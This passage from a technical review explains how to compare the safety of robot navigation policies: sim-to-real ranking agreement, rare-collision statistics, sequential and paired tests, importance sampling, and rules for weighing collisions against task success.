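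- *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five policies and found an MMRV of 0.064. Its rank correlation of 0.60 means that simulation ordered about eight of the ten pairs correctly.

Even when simulated and real results correlate highly, the policy that scores best in simulation may not be the best in reality. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates how much real success a team could lose by choosing that policy. In one test of four policies, the correlation was 0.971, which alone would still allow a loss of about 30 percentage points on a task. The MMRV of 0.014 gives a much tighter limit. If the team chooses the wrong policy, that policy's largest violation is at least as large as the loss. The MMRV is the average of all the policies' largest violations, so the loss can't exceed the number of policies times the MMRV, here 5.6 percentage points.

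*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation is least reliable when policies have similar real success rates. A separate safety measure would be most useful for those policies. These studies compare success, so they don't show whether simulation ranks policies correctly by clearance or collisions.

There is very little evidence on whether simulated results for large navigation models hold on real robots. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLASH beat JanusVLN both in simulation and on the real robot, but with only two systems, the rankings would match by chance half the time. The gap between them grew from 5 percentage points in simulation to 29 on the real robot.

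Rankings in simulation can depend on a single setting. When Pham and colleagues stopped agents from sliding along walls, OmniNav fell from first to third by success rate, behind ETP-R1 and ETPNav. A team that wanted to predict real performance would first have to decide which simulated ranking to trust.

Ivanov and colleagues' tests of lidar racing cars allow a small comparison of safety in simulation and on a real car. With five lidar rays removed in simulation, four controllers ranked in the same order by share of safe runs as they did on the real car, except that the top two tied on the real car. The team chose those rays to imitate a fault it had seen on the real car, and simulation with perfect lidar would not have predicted the real car's crashes.

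## When is one policy safer than another?

A policy that completes 100 test runs without a collision may still collide in almost 3% of its journeys. If its true collision rate is p and the runs are independent, then:

chance of no collisions in n runs = (1 − p)^n

By convention, a rate stops being plausible once this chance drops below 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is where pn = 3:

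highest plausible collision rate ≈ 3 / n

If a policy completes n runs without a collision, we can say with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below about 3 / n. This is called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 runs without a collision. A single collision in those runs raises the limit to about 4.7 / n.

### Telling two collision rates apart

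Suppose one policy collides in 1% of runs and another in 2%, and a team runs each 100 times. The more dangerous policy will record fewer collisions than the safer one about 18% of the time, and the two will tie another 21% of the time.

To work out how many runs are enough, the team first sets two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference between policies that are equally safe. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The formula is:

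runs of each policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each p(1 − p) is the variance of one run's outcome, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For collision rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each policy. Rates of 10% and 20% have the same ratio but need only about 200 runs of each policy, because collisions are ten times as common.

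Tests on real robots rarely come close to these numbers. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note that teams usually compare policies over 20 to 30 hardware runs, where a few lucky successes can reverse a ranking. Even 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of 11%.

### Shared starts and graded measures

A team can often manage with fewer runs if both policies start from the same positions among the same obstacles. Some starts are hard for any policy, and sharing them stops one policy from getting more of the hard ones by luck. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, counts only the starts at which exactly one of the two policies collides. If the policies are equally safe, each should be the one that collides about half the time. The number of shared starts needed is roughly:

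starts = 7.85 × share of starts with different outcomes / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose one policy collides from 1% of starts and another from 2%, and both are tested from the same starts. If the first policy collides only where the second also does, their outcomes differ at 1% of starts, and about 780 starts are enough to tell them apart. If their collisions are unrelated, the outcomes differ at about 3% of starts, and using the same starts for both policies does not reduce the number needed.

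Pham and colleagues ran the agent ETP-R1 with and without their collision-preventing controller from the same 1,839 starts. The controller turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures, and the other 1,620 outcomes stayed the same. If they had used separate random starts instead of pairing the runs, they would have needed about four times as many to estimate the gain in success rate as precisely.

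A measure that gives every run a number, such as minimum clearance, can also need fewer runs than a count of rare collisions:

runs of each policy = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference in averages)²

If two policies differ by 10 cm in average clearance and the standard deviation between runs is 20 cm, 63 runs of each are enough to detect the difference. But average clearance doesn't measure how often a policy collides, and the collision rate can change a lot when typical clearance barely does. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer ships through recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait. In one anchorage area, they added a safety layer that checks each planned movement against the predicted paths of nearby ships. The collision rate fell from 20.4% to 1.1%, but the median of the smallest clearance in each run rose only from 88 to 90 m. The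 safety layer mostly changed the worst runs, which have little effect on the median.

CVaR averages only the worst runs, so it needs more data. The worst tenth of 100 runs contains only ten values, so averaging 100 values takes 1,000 runs. Values also tend to vary more among the worst runs than among ordinary ones, which makes the average even less precise.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true collision rate of 2%, and tests each one 100 times. Each policy has a 13% chance of finishing all 100 runs without a collision, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of them does. If the team picks that policy and publishes its test result, it will report a collision rate of zero, but the policy will still average two collisions per 100 runs.

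Testing the chosen policy on new runs removes this bias, provided the team doesn't use those runs to choose again. The team can also avoid the bias by deciding in advance which version of a policy to report, such as the last one saved in training.

The bias from choosing a policy version on the test episodes can be small when the test set is large. The main results in *JaxNaviSim* came from versions chosen this way. The team then chose versions again using October's traffic and tested them on November and December. The share of ships that reached their goals was only 0.19 percentage points lower on average. Each area had thousands of test episodes, so chance had little effect on the success rates. For a policy with a 90% success rate, the typical chance error is about a third of a percentage point over 7,600 runs, but about four points over 50 runs.

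Chance affects training as well as testing, so running more tests on the same trained policies isn't enough to show which *training method* is safer. In the same ship tests, plain PPO reached the goal in an average of 34% of episodes over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Comparing methods whose results vary this much takes more training seeds.

### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

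If a team repeats an ordinary significance test every few runs and stops as soon as the result looks significant, it will too often find a difference between policies that are equally safe. Five equally spaced checks raise the chance of such a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so a team can stop early and still keep that chance no higher than 5%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a sequential test called N-SCORE. It begins with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

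new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The scores and ξ all lie between 0 and 1. The program can adjust ξ using earlier runs, but it has to fix the value before the next pair. If the new policy isn't better, the evidence doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore stop once the evidence reaches 20 and declare the new policy better.

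Suppose a run scores 1 without a collision and 0 with one, and ξ stays at 0.5. The evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only the old policy collides and by 0.5 when only the new one does. If only the old policy collides in eight pairs, and the new one never collides alone, the evidence reaches 25.6 and the test ends. Pairs in which neither policy collides leave the evidence unchanged, so the test can take a long time when collisions are rare.

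*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces another sequential test, STEP, and compares it with two older ones on robot arms. The last column gives the range over the three tests.

| Task | Success rates compared | Runs available for each | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 to 14 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17 to 23 |
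| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 to 417 |

If the true rates for the carrot task match the observed ones, deciding confidently between the policies would take about 500 runs of each. On the cube task, which is the closest to a comparison of rare collisions, STEP needed the fewest runs, 225, at a stricter significance level of 1%.

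Snyder and colleagues measured how many runs sequential tests save across ten robot-arm tasks. With pass/fail results, the tests saved 25–35% of the 2,000 simulated runs and 16–25% of the 500 hardware runs. Scores that gave credit for partly completed tasks, which measure progress rather than safety, raised the savings to about 70% in simulation and 45% on hardware. These percentages depend on the planned number of runs, which was 50 per policy for each hardware task. A team that had planned more runs would have saved a larger share.

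Ranking many policies raises the chance of a false alarm, because each pair is a separate comparison and twenty policies form 190 pairs. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm probability of 5% or 10% equally among all pairs, which makes every pair harder to decide. AnyRank gives a decided pair's share to the undecided pairs and uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next.

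In one comparison of four real-robot policies, AnyRank needed about half as many runs as the Bonferroni correction. On artificial data with 5 to 20 policies, the reduction ranged from less than 1% to 37%. AnyRank can also use a simulated ranking to decide where to begin, and its guarantee holds even if that ranking is poor. However, using a good ranking may not reduce the number of runs much. In a towel-folding test where simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.89, it reduced the number from 204 to 195.

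AnyRank leaves policies tied when the evidence is too weak to separate them. After 5,106 runs of seven policies, five were still tied for first place. Bradley–Terry models, which many leaderboards use, always give a full ranking, but their ranking of the same policies changed as more data arrived.

All of these guarantees require independent runs under the same conditions. A team that tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon may be measuring the change in light or a weaker battery, so it is better to alternate between the policies.

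### Making rare collisions common

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that an ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate the probability of an event that occurs once in a billion. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem for self-driving cars in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for this:

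weight of a run = probability of its situation in use / probability of its situation in the test

estimated collision rate = sum of the weights of the runs with a collision / number of runs

Suppose a robot meets a narrow doorway in 1% of runs. It collides in 10% of those runs and never collides elsewhere. Its true collision rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs contain one collision on average. If the team puts a narrow doorway in half of the runs, each doorway run has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The 1,000 runs now contain about 50 collisions, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. Ordinary simulation would take about 53,000 runs to reach the same precision.

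The method works badly if it takes too few runs from situations where the policy fails. In this example, runs without a doorway have a weight of 1.98, so a single collision in one of these runs would triple the estimate. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that the estimate can even have infinite variance without safeguards. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary use, since a share of 10% keeps every weight at or below 10.

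A team comparing two policies has to simulate the likely failures of both, because simulations that focus on one policy's weaknesses may rarely include the situations in which the other fails.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to compare two controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. In ordinary simulation, the original controller failed about once in 2,800 runs. A second network predicted which terrain was risky and made it more common. The original controller then failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with about 43 expected in ordinary simulation. After weighting the results to correct for the extra risky terrain, the new controller's failure rate was 59% lower than the original's.

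More failures don't increase precision proportionally, because the weights can be very uneven. When He, Tian and colleagues tested a real robot arm, 50 weighted trials gave only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones.

Newer methods adjust the sampling during the simulation. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use the system's current state to choose what to make more common at each step. On four systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary simulation.

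### When the measures disagree

Even with unlimited runs, two measures can rank policies differently, as average cost and the reachability safety rate did in the VIA experiments. This often happens because the measures weight situations differently.

Suppose two new policies, A and B, each operate in two kinds of situation, an empty corridor (X) and a doorway with people nearby (Y). Policy A chooses a wrong action on 1% of inputs in X and 10% in Y, while policy B chooses a wrong action on 5% of inputs in each.

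| Policy | Errors in X | Errors in Y | Average with equal weights | Average if X makes up 90% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With equal weights, B is slightly better. If the robot spends 90% of its time in empty corridors, A makes fewer than half as many errors as B. A becomes the better policy when empty corridors make up more than five ninths (about 56%) of use.

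The severity of errors can reverse the ranking again. Suppose an error in the corridor scrapes a wall and counts as 1 unit of harm, while an error in the doorway may hit a person and counts as 10. In 1,000 decisions, 900 of them in the corridor, policy A makes 9 errors in the corridor and 10 in the doorway, for a total of 109 units. Policy B makes 45 and 5, for a total of 95, so B is safer. A would be safer if an error in the doorway were less than 7.2 times as bad as one in the corridor.

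The frequencies should come from an operational profile, but a policy also affects which situations it encounters. If A's routes tend to avoid the doorway, fixed weights for X and Y overstate how often A encounters it. It is better to weight the tasks or starting positions, which don't depend on the policy, and let each policy drive from there.

Severity weights are harder to justify because they compare different kinds of harm. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, a warning program with fixed severity weights caught 96.6% of collisions and raised false alarms in 41% of harmless cases. With the adaptive weights described earlier, it caught slightly more collisions but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The paper recommends the fixed weights for most uses because the adaptive weights make sense only if a collision is catastrophic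 compared with an interruption.

### Three ways to choose

Results from *JaxNaviSim* show how much the selection rule can matter. The table covers four training methods in a busy simulated shipping lane, with three seeds each. Every ship followed a copy of the same policy. A run could include both a collision and an arrival. A negative clearance means two hulls overlapped.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Runs with a collision per 100 arrivals | Smallest clearance |
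|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR-PPO | 43.2% | 6.6% | 15 | 650 m |
| BC-FM | 94.4% | 11.5% | 12 | 395 m |
| BC-NF | 79.6% | 13.0% | 16 | 376 m |
| Independent PPO | 99.5% | 56.2% | 56 | −15 m |

One way to compare policies is to exclude those that fail a minimum standard, then rank the rest. The TurtleBot team filtered 780 policies with a verifier and ranked the survivors by bravery. This rule assumes that nothing can make up for failing the standard, which suits legal limits and serious dangers. The result depends on which measure sets the standard. If the ships may collide in at most 10% of runs, only HR-PPO remains, and it misses its goal more than half the time. If they must arrive in at least 90% of runs, BC-FM has the fewest collisions among the remaining policies.

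Chance can also decide whether a policy near the limit passes. Suppose the standard allows at most two collisions in 100 runs. A policy with a true collision rate of 3% passes 42% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% fails 8% of the time. A verifier's proof doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on a sample of runs.

One rule removes a policy only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. People using it must agree on whether higher or lower is better for each measure, but they don't have to weight the measures. Among the ship methods, the rule removes BC-NF, because BC-FM beats it on every measure, but someone still has to choose among the other three.

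The rule becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If 20 policies are scored on two unrelated measures, about four remain on average, but with four measures about eleven do. A policy that never moves also remains, because no other policy can have a lower collision rate.

**Minimise expected harm.** The third rule adds up the consequences:

expected harm = sum over situations of (frequency × chance of failure × severity)

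It always produces a ranking, and it is the only one of the three that uses all the information in the example of policies A and B. But it requires an estimate of every frequency and severity. It also assumes that harms add up, so enough scraped walls can outweigh an injured person. A team that doesn't accept this can first exclude policies with too high a risk of injury, then apply the formula to the rest.

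### Should there be a single score?

A team that has to choose one policy to install will weigh the measures against each other anyway, and a combined score makes the trade-off visible. A combined score is also practical for testing methods such as N-SCORE, which need one number per run.

Some combined scores need no severity estimates, such as the share of runs that reach the goal without any contact. This score reversed the order of two agents that Pham and colleagues tested. OmniNav succeeded more often than ETP-R1 (67.5% against 64.6%), but ETP-R1 had more successes without contact (37.7% against 29.2%). Even this score involves a judgement, since it counts a run that brushes against a door frame as no better than one that never arrives.

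The main argument against a single score is that it doesn't show why a policy did well. A policy may get a low harm score by moving carefully or by hardly moving. Counting collisions per metre helps to distinguish the two. A policy that moves 1 m per run and collides in 1% of runs has one collision per 100 m, while one that moves 20 m and collides in 5% has one per 400 m. But a policy can also lower its collisions per metre by taking detours. Counting collisions per arrival avoids this problem. BC-FM is safer than HR-PPO by that measure in the ship tests, although it collides in more runs.

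A combined score can also include a cost for not arriving. Suppose a missed arrival costs 1 and a collision costs c:

cost per run = share of missed arrivals + c × collision rate

If a missed arrival has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty of c, the average penalty is 0.056 + 0.115c for BC-FM and 0.568 + 0.066c for HR-PPO. HR-PPO has the lower penalty of the two once c is above about 11. But a robot that stays parked has a penalty of exactly 1, which is lower than BC-FM's once c is above about 8, so HR-PPO is never the best choice under this formula. Including a parked robot in every comparison would reveal such cases. If the parked robot has the lowest penalty, none of the policies is safe enough to use.

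People can also choose the weights after seeing the results, to favour the policy they prefer. Fixing the weights before the tests prevents this. If the team also publishes the separate measures, readers can apply their own weights. It helps if the team states where the ranking changes, such as the factor of 7.2 for policies A and B. B is the better choice whether readers think hitting a person is 10 or 100 times as bad as scraping a wall.
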